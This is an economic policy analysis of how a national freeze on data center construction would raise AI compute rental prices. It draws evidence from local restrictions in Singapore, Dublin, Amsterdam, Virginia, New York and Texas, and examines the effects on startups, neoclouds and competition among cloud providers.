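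The cost of credit may matter more. *The Perilous State of the AI Trade* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) reports that CoreWeave pays about 7 percent on most of its debt, but that buyers of its ordinary bonds now want 15 to 16 percent. Borrowing $104,000 for a chip at 15 percent instead of 7 costs an extra $8,300 in the first year, or 95 cents for every hour the chip runs.

These costs apply only to new chips. They raise rental prices only by discouraging companies from adding capacity, which lets owners of older chips charge more without having paid anything extra. An owner can therefore earn scarcity rent from a memory shortage or a credit squeeze just as it can from a building freeze.

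Buildings with power, the one input a freeze would directly restrict, were also scarce. SemiAnalysis lists data center space and gas turbines among the things that became more expensive. 451 Research, also part of S&P Global, estimates that running the GPU servers it expects manufacturers to ship will require more than 60 gigawatts of additional data center capacity worldwide by the end of 2030.

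Every new chip needs data center space, so compute can grow only as fast as the scarcer of the two allows. Suppose that in one year manufacturers could supply enough chips for total compute to reach 2.5 times its current level, and companies could build enough space for it to triple. Compute would then reach 2.5 times its current level. A construction freeze that limited compute to what fits in existing buildings, say 1.4 times the current level, would prevent most of that growth. But if a memory shortage would have held compute to 1.3 times the current level anyway, the freeze would not reduce growth that year.

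A freeze would also ease the other shortages somewhat, because companies that can't build need fewer chips, less memory and smaller loans. Chips meant for new American data centers could be used to refit existing ones, or go to data centers abroad if the law allowed exports.

### What a freeze might add

By the earlier price formula, the price with a freeze divided by the price without one is

(supply growth without a freeze / supply growth with one)^(1/e)

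The price increases of 2026 aren't enough to determine e, the elasticity of demand. When the price of one-year H100 contracts rose 38 percent, demand at the old price could have outgrown supply by 18 percent (if e was 0.5), 38 percent (if e was 1) or 91 percent (if e was 2).

SemiAnalysis calls demand "relatively inelastic (for now)" because AI tools return perhaps five to ten times what they cost, so prices could rise a long way before customers gave up the tools. That suggests a low e. But Ara Kharazian, an economist at the business payments company Ramp, told Phillips that the heaviest users of AI are slowing their spending the most, since a fairly cheap model now does much of the work. Companies that can switch to cheaper models so easily could also cut back on compute if it became more expensive, which suggests a higher e.

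In the November figures, token use grew 79 percent while the price fell 39 percent. That would make e about 1.2 if the lower price had caused all the growth, but it surely did not, because AI use was growing anyway and the move to cheaper models itself lowered the average price. Tokens from a small model also need less computing, so demand for chips grew by less than demand for tokens.

The table therefore uses three values of e and three versions of a one-year freeze. In the mild version, compute would have doubled without the freeze but still grows to 1.7 times its starting level through refits, better software and foreign construction. In the middle version, it would have grown to 2.5 times its starting level but grows to only 1.4 times, about what refits alone would allow. In the severe version, it would have tripled but does not grow. The figures show how much higher the price would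 be than without a freeze.

| One-year freeze | e = 0.5 | e = 1 | e = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild (2.0 against 1.7) | 38% | 18% | 8% |
| Middle (2.5 against 1.4) | 219% | 79% | 34% |
| Severe (3.0 against 1.0) | 800% | 200% | 73% |

The estimates run from 8 to 800 percent. The highest is implausible, because e would not stay at 0.5 for a whole year. If e is between 1 and 2 after a year and the law allows refits, the middle row gives an increase of 34 to 79 percent. A B200 that would otherwise rent for $6.94 an hour would then rent for between $9.30 and $12.40.

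A chip shortage would shrink these numbers. If chip supply limited compute to 1.6 times its starting level, a freeze that limited it to 1.4 times would raise the price by 14 percent instead of 79 percent when e is 1. A freeze would also have less effect at first if many servers were idle when it began.

The estimates apply to new contracts, so the average customer would see a smaller increase during the first year. On-demand renters would pay the new price soonest, if they could find chips. In early 2026, sellers ran out of on-demand H100s before their posted prices changed.

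## What happened where data center construction was restricted

Several cities and states have restricted new data centers since 2019. All of these limits were narrower than S. 4214, and companies blocked in one place could usually build in another, so local price effects understate how much a national freeze would affect prices.

Most of the evidence also concerns data center space rather than chips. Colocation landlords rent powered rooms to customers who bring their own servers, and they charge a monthly rate per kilowatt. Property firms survey those rents and vacancy rates.

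### Singapore

In 2019 Singapore's government stopped releasing state land for data centers and stopped new ones on state land that companies already leased. Because the state owns most industrial land, this closed nearly the whole market to new projects. Officials were worried about how much electricity data centers used, which was about 7 percent of the country's supply in 2020.

Existing data centers kept running, and companies could finish projects that already had approval, so supply kept growing in the early years of the pause. One of these projects was a 150-megawatt data center that Facebook had announced in 2018. The Ministry of Trade and Industry later told parliament that 14 data centers with 768 megawatts of capacity had won approval on industrial state land over about five years, or roughly 150 megawatts a year.

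In January 2022 the government said it would allow some new projects again, and in July it opened a competition for about 60 megawatts. Applicants could ask for 10 to 30 megawatts each and had to meet strict energy efficiency standards. Officials also weighed what each project would do for the economy. They received more than 20 proposals and in July 2023, four years after the pause began, chose four totaling about 80 megawatts.

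The winners of the competition were Microsoft, the American data center company Equinix, the Chinese operator GDS, and a partnership of the Australian operator AirTrunk and ByteDance, which owns TikTok. Microsoft, Equinix and AirTrunk already ran data centers in Singapore. GDS was the only winner that did not already own one there, but it too was a large company, with sites under way across the border in Malaysia.

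The 80 megawatts can't have changed ownership shares much either way, since it was less than 6 percent of the roughly 1,400 megawatts of data centers Singapore had in 2024. If GDS received a quarter of it, its share of the total would be about 1.4 percent. The government opened a second competition, for at least 200 megawatts, in December 2025.

Data center space in Singapore became very scarce. The property firm CBRE reported in *Global Data Center Trends 2023* that vacancy was below 2 percent, with only about 4 megawatts available. Rents were the highest of any city in the survey, at $300 to $450 per kilowatt per month for a mid-sized customer, compared with $115 to $125 in Chicago. A year later, vacancy was about 1 percent and rents were $315 to $480.

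Contract renewals are a better guide to the pause's effect than the gap between Singapore and Chicago, because they compare old and new rents for the same space, and Singapore was already an expensive place to build. Keppel DC REIT, a listed landlord with more than half its property in Singapore, reported that rents on the contracts it renewed in 2024 rose by an average of 39 percent, largely because of Singapore. If the entrenchment claim is right, an owner of existing space should see increases like this.

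But rents also rose where nobody had stopped construction. CBRE's average asking rent across the main US markets rose 18.6 percent in 2023 and 12.6 percent in 2024, a combined 34 percent. The two measures differ because asking rents are for new customers, while Keppel's old contracts may have been signed several years earlier. Still, a large part of Keppel's gain probably came from demand and construction costs that were rising everywhere.

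These rents imply a fairly small effect on the cost of computing. An H100 in an eight-chip server needs about 1.25 kilowatts, so space for it costs 51 to 77 cents an hour at Singapore's 2023 rents and about 21 cents at Chicago's. The difference of 30 to 57 cents matters for a chip that rents for $2 or $3 an hour, but it would not price most customers out. Customers can put the same chip in another country, which limits rents in Singapore. The difference could be far larger under a national freeze.

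Many companies took that option. The Malaysian state of Johor, just across the strait from Singapore, had about 10 megawatts of data centers in 2021. By 2024 it had more than a gigawatt, counting projects under construction or planned. Newcomers, including GDS, were able to build there.

### Dublin

Ireland restricted data centers' grid connections rather than their construction. In November 2021, its energy regulator told the grid operators to judge each data center application by whether the local grid was already strained, whether the applicant could supply its own power, and whether it could cut its use when electricity ran short. EirGrid, the national transmission operator, then indicated that it was unlikely to connect new data centers around Dublin before 2028.

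Companies with signed connection agreements kept them. EirGrid, Ireland's grid operator, had contracts to supply data centers with about 1,800 megawatts, much of which was still unused. Owners could therefore keep expanding for years while new applicants waited. Ireland's Central Statistics Office found that data centers' electricity use grew by 31 percent in 2022, 20 percent in 2023 and 10 percent in 2024. Their share of the country's metered electricity rose from 14 percent in 2021 to 22 percent in 2024.

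An unused grid connection in Dublin therefore became much more valuable after 2021. This favored companies that had applied early, mostly hyperscalers and large landlords, but did not fully protect them. In 2024 the local council refused Google permission to expand its campus in west Dublin, citing the lack of grid capacity.

Dublin offers little evidence about rents, because hyperscalers own most of its data centers and use them for their own services. In December 2025 the regulator replaced the old rules with a policy that allows new grid connections if the data center provides enough generation or storage to match its demand. A company with the money to build a power plant can meet that condition more easily than a startup.

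### Amsterdam

In July 2019 Amsterdam and the neighboring municipality of Haarlemmermeer stopped accepting new data centers for a year. Companies with permits could still build. In 2020 both places allowed new projects again, in designated areas and under tighter rules on land and energy.

Amsterdam's one-year pause probably had little effect on prices. It delayed buildings that would not have opened for another year or two, and it ended before the city's vacant data center space filled up. In its surveys at the time, CBRE estimated vacancy across Europe's largest markets at well above 10 percent.

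A later Dutch rule looks much more like entrenchment. In February 2022 the national government barred new data centers that covered more than 10 hectares and used at least 70 megawatts. It exempted parts of Hollands Kroon and Het Hogeland, two municipalities where Microsoft and Google already had large campuses. Meta had no Dutch campus. It was planning one at Zeewolde, outside the exempt areas, but abandoned the plan that year.

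Local opposition and a vote in the Dutch senate had already put Meta's planned data center in Zeewolde in doubt, so the rule alone did not keep Meta out. But after the rule, a hyperscaler that wanted to build at that scale had to choose between two places where a competitor was already established. The government had chosen them for their grid connections and distance from cities. A rule can favor incumbents unintentionally, because the places best suited to data centers often already have them.

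### Northern Virginia

In July 2022, the utility Dominion Energy told developers in eastern Loudoun County, part of the world's largest data center market, that it could not deliver all the electricity they had requested, perhaps until 2026. It had enough generation, but the local transmission lines could not carry enough power. Data centers that already had power kept it, and Dominion soon resumed some connections in stages.

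CBRE's figures for the following years are as consistent with a national boom as with a shortage. Across the main US markets, including Northern Virginia, vacancy fell from 3.2 percent at the end of 2022 to 1.9 percent at the end of 2024, while rents rose by the 34 percent given above. Rents also rose in cities without Dominion's problem, so the delays can't explain the whole increase in Virginia.

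The clearer effect was on location. In 2024, tenants took up about 706 megawatts of additional space in Atlanta and 452 in Northern Virginia, the first time Atlanta's total was higher. Large companies also moved within Virginia. In January 2023, Amazon announced plans to spend $35 billion by 2040 on new campuses across the state. A company of that size could look for land and power in a dozen counties at once, while a small cloud company with one planned building in Loudoun had to wait or rent.

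### New York

New York became the first state to impose a data center moratorium when Governor Kathy Hochul signed the order on July 14, 2026. Korolov (2026), in *Data center energy constraints and moratoriums are mounting*, reports that it is due to last one year while the state studies how data centers affect energy demand. The moratorium freezes discretionary permits from the state's environmental agency for sites of 50 megawatts or more, according to Live in the Future's blog post *America's Compute NIMBYs Have Frozen 38 GW of Data Center Capacity* (2026).

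New companies could still build data centers below the threshold. At the densities Nvidia gives for its Rubin chips, a 49-megawatt site could hold 14,000 to 19,600 of them, equivalent to about 123,000 to 172,000 H100s. That is enough for a substantial cloud business, but too few for a frontier developer that wants all its chips at one site.

A 500-megawatt site planned by Stream Data Centers may go ahead despite the moratorium. It would cover 2.2 million square feet at an industrial park in Genesee County, next to the historic homeland of the Tonawanda Seneca Nation. Compute Forecast's *New York Banned Data Centers—Except This Massive Project* describes it as the exception to the moratorium and a test of whether the state can influence projects already in local permitting. The dispute over land rights, the environment and electricity was still going on in early December.

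If Stream builds while others wait, it will own one of the few large sites in the state to open in the years after the moratorium. In May, very large power users were waiting for New York's grid operator to connect more than 12 gigawatts of demand, and Stream's project would be only about 4 percent of that. Stream is an established developer but not a hyperscaler. As is usual with grandfathering, the advantage here goes to companies that filed early.

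The moratorium is too recent to have changed rents. A 50-megawatt site that lost its permit in July would not have opened this year.

### Texas

The Texas freeze began in two stages, so reports disagree about its start date. On August 3, 2026, Governor Greg Abbott ordered the state's utility regulator and ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, to audit every data center seeking a grid connection. *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (Office of the Texas Governor, 2026) says that no project could move forward until the audit was finished. On September 21, Abbott also halted environmental permits for data centers (Cobler, 2026, *Texas pauses environmental permit approval for data centers*). The freeze on grid connections therefore began on August 3, although *Texas Lifts Short-Lived Data Center Moratorium Despite Clear Public Opposition* (Hawking, 2026) dates the moratorium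 to September.

The seven weeks between the two orders mattered to developers that planned to generate their own electricity. A data center with its own gas plant doesn't need the grid, but it needs an air permit, which it could still get until September 21.

Neither order applied to data centers that were already running. Cobler (2026), in *Texas data center projects must stop until state audits them*, counts 335 of these and more than 1,800 projects of all kinds waiting for grid connections. ERCOT also postponed Batch Zero, a study to assess many large connection requests together. The law firm DLA Piper warns in *Texas data center directive pauses ERCOT grid-connection progress pending audit* (2026) that the delay could disrupt power contracts, equipment orders and leases.

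The Texas permit freeze did not stop all work on data center permits. Baddour (2026), in *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Abbott's Pause, Report Finds*, describes 35 permit actions that two watchdog groups found in the weeks after the September order. Regulators fast-tracked or assigned engineers to 14 applications, approved stormwater coverage for 11, certified emissions estimates for seven and published notices for three. Abbott's office replied that the pause applied to approving permits, not processing them. An automated system also issued permits for 17 data centers, and the state later suspended those permits.

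Abbott lost the election on November 3 to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised a stricter moratorium. Two weeks later, Foxhall (2026), in *Texas officials resume environmental permits for data centers*, reported that regulators had resumed permitting after a freeze of about eight weeks. ERCOT had aimed to file its audit on December 10, but Abbott's office reportedly declared the investigation complete.

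The eight-week freeze in Texas was too short to test what a freeze does to prices. Chip rents rose that fall, but a data center whose permit was delayed from September to November would not have opened in time to affect them anyway. The Texas freeze is better evidence of who benefits when a freeze starts and stops. Developers have about two months to get approvals before Hinojosa takes office in January, and the ones with land, engineers and a finished application can use that time. The most prominent approval so far went to SpaceX, already a large owner of AI compute, for a $24 billion project in the Rio Grande Valley with its own 750-megawatt gas plant.

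Some established operators welcomed the August audit. Data Center Richness' *5 Notable Data Center Links, Aug 8 2026* (2026) quotes Chris Crosby, chief executive of Compass Datacenters, complaining about speculators who wanted grid connections only to resell them. The president of Stream, the company behind the Genesee County project, made a similar point. If the audit removes speculators, established builders get power sooner and pay less for it. They would gain from a shorter line for new connections, not from a shortage of data centers, and any newcomer with a real project would gain too.

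A long freeze in Texas would have been a much better test. In *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan*, written for SemiAnalysis, Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen (2026) expect the state to add close to 30 percent of new US capacity in 2028. They estimated that a pause lasting until the legislature acts and its new rules take effect could run for almost a year. Hinojosa may still impose one. Republicans control the state senate, so any law ending it would need a deal between the parties.

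### How much capacity local bans have held up

Interconnected's *Fear of AI bubble could pop the bubble* describes a tracker that listed 55 local data center moratoriums in April 2026 and 183 by about August. By October there were more than 300. Estimates of the capacity they have held up range from 2.3 to 38 gigawatts, mainly because the estimates count different things.

SemiAnalysis estimated the delay from local moratoriums by checking projects one by one. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* reports its finding that about 21 gigawatts of planned data centers were in areas with moratoriums, but only three projects, totaling 2.3 gigawatts, were likely to be late. For the other projects, the ban did not cover the site, did not affect a permit the project still needed, or would expire before the developer needed the permit. A month earlier,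 SemiAnalysis had estimated that 1.5 of 20 gigawatts would be delayed. Both estimates exclude the Texas permit freeze.

The high figure comes from the research firm Bernstein, as reported in a Live in the Future post. It covers capacity "stranded" by community opposition, zoning fights and regulation of any kind. It counts projects that moved to another county together with those that were cancelled, although a relocated project still adds to national supply. The figure may also be worldwide rather than American. The post gives the stranded share as 11 percent and the worldwide pipeline as 338 gigawatts, and 11 percent of 338 is about 37. If the figure was calculated this way, the US part is smaller.

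The Tom's Hardware headline also contains the number 38, but there it is the gigawatts of new capacity due to open in 2027.

Larger numbers measure capacity that a rule could affect. Data Center World's *Data Center Digest* cites a BloombergNEF estimate that the Texas grid audit could affect 49.8 gigawatts, about a fifth of the US pipeline. *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America’s Planned Data Centers* (Thomas, 2026) counts everything planned in nine states whose governor or governor-elect has promised or imposed a pause.

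| Gigawatts | What the figure covers | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3 | Projects that local moratoriums will probably delay, without the Texas permit freeze | Tom's Hardware |
| About 21 | All planned projects in areas with local moratoriums | Tom's Hardware |
| 38 | Projects "stranded" by any kind of opposition, possibly worldwide | Live in the Future |
| 49.8 | Projects exposed to the Texas grid audit | Data Center World |
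| 158.6 | Planned projects in nine states where a governor backs a pause | Thomas |
| 474 | All requests to connect to the Texas grid | Office of the Texas Governor |

The research group Data Center Watch separately tracks the dollar value of blocked or delayed projects. Korolov reports that local opposition and other obstacles blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* gives 45 projects worth $68 billion for the second quarter. Together, these projects total about 20 gigawatts if the values cover only buildings and power equipment, at $10 million per megawatt, but about 4 gigawatts if they include the chips, at $50 million per megawatt. Some of these projects will have restarted elsewhere.

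The 2.3 gigawatt figure is the best of these estimates for judging the effect on the supply of compute, because it is the only one based on whether projects will open later than planned. SemiAnalysis sells its forecasts to investors and developers, who can check them against what opens, but the forecasts depend on its judgment of how each local government will treat each permit. The estimate is likely to become outdated soon, because Oregon has since frozen air and water permits until July 2027 and several new governors take office in January.

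A delay of that size would barely affect prices. The delayed capacity is 6 percent of what is due in 2027 and a smaller share of the total stock. Even if no data centers existed at the start of the year, the price of compute would rise by less than 7 percent, according to the earlier price formula with a demand elasticity of 1.

A freeze in a state as large as Texas could raise the price of compute more. About 15 gigawatts of US data centers were operating in early 2026, and companies had another 56.7 gigawatts under construction in November. The estimates here assume that all of that is running when 2028 begins and that, without a freeze, companies would add the 62.2 gigawatts SemiAnalysis forecasts for the year. If a freeze delayed Texas' share of the new capacity until 2029, the price of compute at the end of 2028 would be about 16 percent higher with an elasticity of 1, and 8 percent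 higher with an elasticity of 2. If a national freeze stopped all 62.2 gigawatts, the increases would be 87 and 37 percent. The estimates also assume that every megawatt does the same amount of computing and that no one refits an old site or moves a blocked project to another state. Companies did move projects after the limits in Singapore and Northern Virginia, but a national freeze would leave them only foreign sites.

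## Startups and smaller cloud companies

A small company that rents chips can lose out in a shortage even if it will pay the higher price, because the owner may prefer another customer. Krea, a startup that makes image-generation models, had trouble renting more chips in 2026, according to Digital Today, a Korean technology site summarizing a report by The Information. Krea had earlier rented several hundred of Nvidia's Blackwell chips for six months at $2.80 an hour, when several cloud companies wanted its business. When it looked for more, it could not reach some of their sales representatives. They later quoted much higher prices and asked for a three-year commitment. Krea eventually paid about $3.70 an hour, 32 percent more than before.

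### How owners choose among customers

Digital Today reports that as demand from developers such as Anthropic rose, large cloud companies gave priority to their own needs and big customers, and limited what smaller customers could rent. Many startups had two- or three-year contracts that were about to expire, which let the cloud companies raise the price or give the chips to someone else.

Owners also prefer long commitments, and a startup with enough cash for two years can't credibly promise five years of rent. SemiAnalysis reports that AI developers dominate the market for four- and five-year contracts, which often cover 50 or 100 megawatts (about 24,000 to 48,000 GB300 chips). A cloud company can fill a building with a few such deals instead of dozens of small ones. The large developers have also been renewing their old H100 contracts, so those chips don't return to the market.

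Paying for compute in advance favors companies that can raise money cheaply. The Energy Mag's *Microsoft Committed $7 Billion Upfront in Nebius AI Deal* (2026) reports that Microsoft will pay the AI cloud company Nebius up to $17.39 billion through 2031, about 40 percent of it upfront as Nebius delivers the capacity. Paying $1 million one year early would cost Microsoft $50,000 if its capital costs 5 percent a year, but it would cost a startup $250,000 if its investors expect a 25 percent annual return.

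A customer's credit standing matters because cloud companies borrow against their contracts. Campbell writes in *Demand Heats Up For Spend Now, Lease Later AI Financing* that one of the most important questions in financing AI data centers is who the tenant will be. As calculated earlier, borrowing the cost of a new chip at 15 percent instead of 7 adds about 95 cents to the cost of each hour the chip runs. If a cloud company had to borrow at the higher rate to rent to a startup, the startup would have to pay about 95 cents more per hour than a hyperscaler to be an equally attractive customer.

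Some hyperscalers earn money from their credit standing alone. SemiAnalysis describes deals in which a hyperscaler rents a neocloud's chips, passes them on to an AI developer and keeps part of the revenue. The neocloud gets a cheaper loan because the hyperscaler has promised to pay.

Existing relationships help too, since an owner with more requests than chips can pick its tenants. The venture investor Tomasz Tunguz lists "relationship based selling" among the features of the 2026 shortage. Some owners also want smaller tenants, since a cloud company that depends on two or three large ones can lose much of its revenue if one leaves. At a sponsored panel hosted by The Information, Charles Fisher, the finance chief of the neocloud Lambda, said that more than 10,000 customers of its public cloud supplied roughly a third of its revenue.

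Small buyers can partly make up for their size by acting together. General Catalyst, a venture capital firm, has been working to set up a shared pool of GPUs and to negotiate with cloud companies on behalf of the startups it funds. This could get the startups better terms, but under a freeze it would mostly redistribute a fixed number of chips.

### Three kinds of startup

How much a freeze would raise a small firm's costs, the danger that ACT warns of, depends on how the firm uses AI.

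**Startups that train models** are the most exposed. They need many chips in one place, and renting them is often one of their largest costs. Suppose a startup rents 300 chips around the clock, spends $9 million a year on everything else, including staff, earns $6 million a year and has $20 million in the bank. The table shows how long its cash lasts at Krea's old price, at Krea's new price, and at 50 percent above the new price. That increase is within the 34 to 79 percent range estimated earlier for a one-year freeze that allows refits. In the last column, the startup signs a three-year contract and pays a quarter of it in advance, which reduces its later bills by a quarter.

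| Price per chip-hour | Compute cost per year | Cash lasts, paying monthly | Cash lasts, paying 25% upfront |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2.80 | $7.4 million | 23 months | 20 months |
| $3.70 | $9.7 million | 19 months | 15 months |
| $5.54 | $14.6 million | 14 months | 8 months |

At the highest price, the prepayment alone is $10.9 million, more than half of the startup's cash. The contract also outlasts the startup's money by more than two years, so a careful owner might refuse to sign. The startup could keep its compute bill at $7.4 million by renting only about 150 chips, but then each training run would take roughly twice as long.

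**Startups that run open-weight models**, which developers publish for anyone to use, need chips to answer customers' requests. They can rent a few at a time in several places, so they have more suppliers to choose from. But some of them do little except rent chips and resell the output. Such a company might take in $10 million, pay $6 million in rent and $3 million in other costs, and keep $1 million. If rents rose by half, it would have to raise its prices by 30 percent to keep the same profit. It might survive with fewer customers, because competitors that rent would have to raise their prices too, but competitors that own their chips would not have to pay the higher rent.

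The Information's *AI Inference Startups Are Quietly Buying Their Own Chips* reports that such startups have had trouble finding enough capacity and that some have started buying chips. Collide, a startup that develops AI agents, is also building its own system, which it expects to cost less than renting over several years. During a freeze, a startup with its own chips would need existing space with power to run them. A few servers in an ordinary office would fall below S. 4214's hardware threshold, but several hundred Blackwell chips would usually need a data center.

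**Startups that buy model output** from a larger developer are least directly exposed to a rise in chip rents. Suppose a startup spends $1 million of its $10 million budget on model output, and chips account for half of what the developer charges. If rents rise by 50 percent and the developer passes on the whole increase, the startup's bill rises by $250,000, or 2.5 percent of its budget. In November 2026, average token prices fell even as chip rents rose.

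These startups are more exposed to rationing by the developer. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* describes limits on how much subscribers can use, and default settings that send requests to smaller models. According to Tunguz, Anthropic once limited its newest model to about forty organizations for capacity and security reasons. A startup whose product depends on the best model could lose customers to a competitor with access to it.

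A company can move from one group to another as it grows. Roman Chernin, a co-founder of Nebius, said at another sponsored panel hosted by The Information that new AI apps often start with a large developer's closed model to test demand, but that once they grow, they have to cut their compute costs or run out of money. They can do that by switching to a smaller open-weight model on rented chips, though a freeze would reduce the savings.

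### How the shortage of 2022 and 2023 ended

Demand for H100s surged after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. Activant Capital, an investment firm, says that by late 2023 a significant share of the newest H100s in Microsoft's Azure cloud were going to OpenAI, while startups faced long waits and limits on use. The venture firms Andreessen Horowitz and Index Ventures assembled their own pools of GPUs for the companies they funded, according to Longport's *算力 “阶级森严”?*, a Chinese-language summary of The Information's reporting. Chernin recalled startups signing three- and four-year contracts without knowing whether they would still exist when the contracts ended.

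New supply ended that shortage. Nvidia's annual data center revenue rose from about $15 billion to $115 billion in two years, and neoclouds borrowed to install many of the chips. H100 rental prices fell by more than half, so startups that had signed long contracts at the peak were paying more than new customers.

A construction freeze would block much of that kind of recovery, since only companies that already had space could install many more chips. Startups would also face the same risk as in 2023, because those that signed long contracts during the freeze could still be paying high prices after Congress lifted it.

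Startups that rented too much computing power in 2026 can recover some of the cost by subletting it. *Some AI Startups Rented Too Much GPU Power* (Faisal, 2026) describes a small but growing resale market for servers that sit idle between training runs. One seller earned tens of millions of dollars a month from its main business, so it was not subletting out of desperation. Subletting lets other small companies get chips without a multi-year contract, and Faisal also reports that prices for multi-year rentals were falling. By December, access was probably somewhat easier than when Krea was looking for chips.

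### Neoclouds between higher rents and expensive debt

Under a freeze, a neocloud would earn more from its installed chips as its contracts expired, but it would lose the growth that its lenders and shareholders have paid for. If CoreWeave could reprice all of the roughly 850,000 H100e it owned at the end of 2025, each $1 rise in the hourly price per H100e would add about $6 billion in annual revenue at 80 percent use. If its contracts last three years and expire evenly, it could reprice only a third of the chips in the first year, so the same $1 rise would add about $2 billion in annual revenue. That is close to the $2.13 billion analysts expect CoreWeave to lose in 2026.

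CoreWeave has around $50 billion of debt, according to BNN Bloomberg's *CoreWeave shares, bonds slide further as AI debt fears mount* (2026). Annual interest on that debt would be $3.5 billion at 7 percent and $7.5 billion at 15 percent, compared with expected revenue of nearly $13 billion. In August the company raised its 2026 spending forecast to between $35 billion and $39 billion. A freeze could leave part of that money tied up in unfinished data centers.

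In October, insuring CoreWeave's debt against default cost about 10 percent of the sum insured per year, which BNN Bloomberg says implied a nearly 63 percent chance of default within five years. That figure follows if lenders would lose half their money in a default:

1 − exp(−0.10 × 5 / 0.5) = 63 percent

Under the more usual assumption that they would lose 60 percent, the probability is 57 percent. Both figures probably overstate the real risk, because the price of insurance also includes compensation for bearing that risk.

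Credit has tightened for the whole industry. Parekh reports that worldwide AI debt issuance fell from $113 billion in June to $23 billion in September. In October, Nebius took a 364-day loan from Citi, according to Second Order by TKN's *Neoclouds Stack* (2026). If a freeze began before the loan came due, Nebius would have to persuade new lenders that the chips it was already running could support the debt.

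The Next Web's *Nebius revenue grew 454%* shows how much Nebius depends on future capacity. The company expects revenue of $3 billion to $3.4 billion in 2026 and capital spending of $20 billion to $25 billion. It also expects customers to prepay more than $9 billion, and by midyear it held almost $6 billion for services it had not yet provided. If a freeze stopped it from opening the data halls it had promised, it could lose later payments and might have to refund some earlier ones.

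Loans often last longer than the contracts behind them. Global Data Center Hub's *The Contracts Run Three Years. CoreWeave's Newest Debt Runs Five* (2026) describes a $2.6 billion loan to CoreWeave that lasts about five years and is backed by customer contracts that average about three. For roughly the final two years of the loan, CoreWeave will have to find new customers at the market price. That price would be high during a freeze, which would help CoreWeave. But if the freeze ended in the third year, prices might start to fall just as the contracts expired. A lender would therefore have to guess when Congress would end the freeze.

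A freeze would change the value of neoclouds' collateral. McNulty (2026), in *Nobody knows what a used GPU cluster is worth*, points out that a GPU cluster's value depends on how well it is running and whether the team that knows it is still there, and lenders can't easily see either. Powered buildings are easier to value, and a freeze would make them scarcer. A neocloud that owned its sites could probably borrow more against them, while one that leased its data centers would have only chips and contracts to pledge.

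Nvidia has helped some customers get credit, mainly to sell chips for new data centers. In August it announced a $105 billion guarantee for an OpenAI campus in Ohio, and OpenAI promised to use only Nvidia equipment there. Technopolis News' *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply* (2026) reports that the guarantee takes effect only once financing, land, power and the purchase of computing equipment are under way. A freeze would leave Nvidia with few new campuses to guarantee, though the company might help neoclouds pay for refits instead.

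A neocloud that can't borrow to refit its sites would fall behind owners that have the money. Feeley (2026) predicts in *Are the Neoclouds Done?* that companies with strong credit and their own power supply will buy the weaker ones at a discount. That could happen without a freeze, because the credit squeeze is already under way. A freeze would raise the sale price of a failing neocloud's sites and might rescue companies that already have most of their chips running. Companies with most of their capacity still on order would be more likely to fail, and hyperscalers would be well placed to buy their sites.

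### Renting from a competitor

Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent chips to companies whose products compete with their own. These cloud companies can give their own teams the newest chips, make competing customers wait, or sell their own AI products at prices those customers can't match after paying rent. They may also learn from customers' usage which products are growing.

Scarcity makes it cheaper for a chip owner to turn a competitor away. Suppose a startup offers $6.00 an hour for a chip. If the owner refuses, enough of the startup's customers would switch to the owner's product to earn it 30 cents per chip-hour. When there are spare chips, the chip may sit idle, and the owner would give up nearly $6.00 to gain 30 cents. In a shortage, another tenant might take the chip at $5.80, so refusing would cost the owner 20 cents and leave it 10 cents ahead. The startup is also less likely to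 find chips elsewhere, so the owner can expect to win more of its customers.

Companies that own AI compute do not always use it to harm the companies that rent from them. SpaceX rents to Anthropic even though both develop frontier models, and Google and Amazon own shares in Anthropic, so they profit when it grows. Most startups are also too small for a hyperscaler to gain much by harming them. The risk is greatest for a startup with a fast-growing product in a market the owner cares about, such as coding tools.

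In January 2025 the staff of the US Federal Trade Commission published a report on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and on Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The deals required the developers to spend much of the money they received on their investors' cloud services, and gave the cloud companies rights including a share of revenue and access to confidential information. The staff warned that such partnerships could reduce other developers' access to chips and engineers, and could make it harder for the partners to switch cloud providers. The report did not accuse any company of breaking the law.

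Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI gave it 20 percent of OpenAI's revenue and access to its intellectual property, under 2025 terms described by the AI Now Institute. A startup without such a partnership with a cloud company has to compete for whatever chips the partners leave.

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority completed an investigation of the cloud market in July 2025. It estimated that Amazon and Microsoft each received 30 to 40 percent of what British customers spent on cloud infrastructure, and found that fewer than 1 percent of customers switched provider each year. Fees for moving data out and technical differences between clouds made switching hard, and Microsoft's licensing terms made its software more expensive to run on competitors' clouds. The inquiry group recommended that the authority consider giving both companies "strategic market status", which would let it impose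 rules on their conduct. The authority had separately concluded that it could not review the two companies' partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic as mergers.

In November 2025 the European Commission opened investigations into whether Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds should count as "gatekeepers" under the EU's Digital Markets Act, and aimed to finish in about a year. Neither the US report nor the British decision established that a cloud company had denied chips to a customer because the two competed. The remedies regulators have discussed, such as lower switching fees, would help less during a freeze, since customers gain little from being able to leave if every other cloud is full.

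### Doing more with fewer chips

One argument against the entrenchment claim is that expensive compute gives an advantage to companies that need less of it. The usual example is the Chinese company DeepSeek, which reported that the final training run of its V3 model used 2,048 Nvidia chips and would have cost about $5.6 million at rental prices. Even if rental prices tripled, a well-funded startup could pay for a run of that size. However, the $5.6 million excludes staff, failed experiments and earlier research, and the AI Now Institute notes a widespread belief that DeepSeek also trained on the outputs of an OpenAI model.

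Startups have found cheaper ways to serve customers too. Higgsfield, a video-generation app, attracted 11 million users in its first five months. Chernin said the company predicted demand to avoid renting too many chips, and gave paying users faster and better results than free users. Customers' move to cheaper models in November 2026 also suggests that many tasks don't need the most capable model.

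The AI Now Institute argues that large cloud companies win either way. If compute stays scarce, they control the supply, and if models become more efficient, they can serve more customers at lower cost. More efficient models can even increase the demand for chips, an effect known as the Jevons paradox. If efficiency improves by a factor of k and prices fall by the same factor, the number of chips that customers need changes by

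k^(e − 1)

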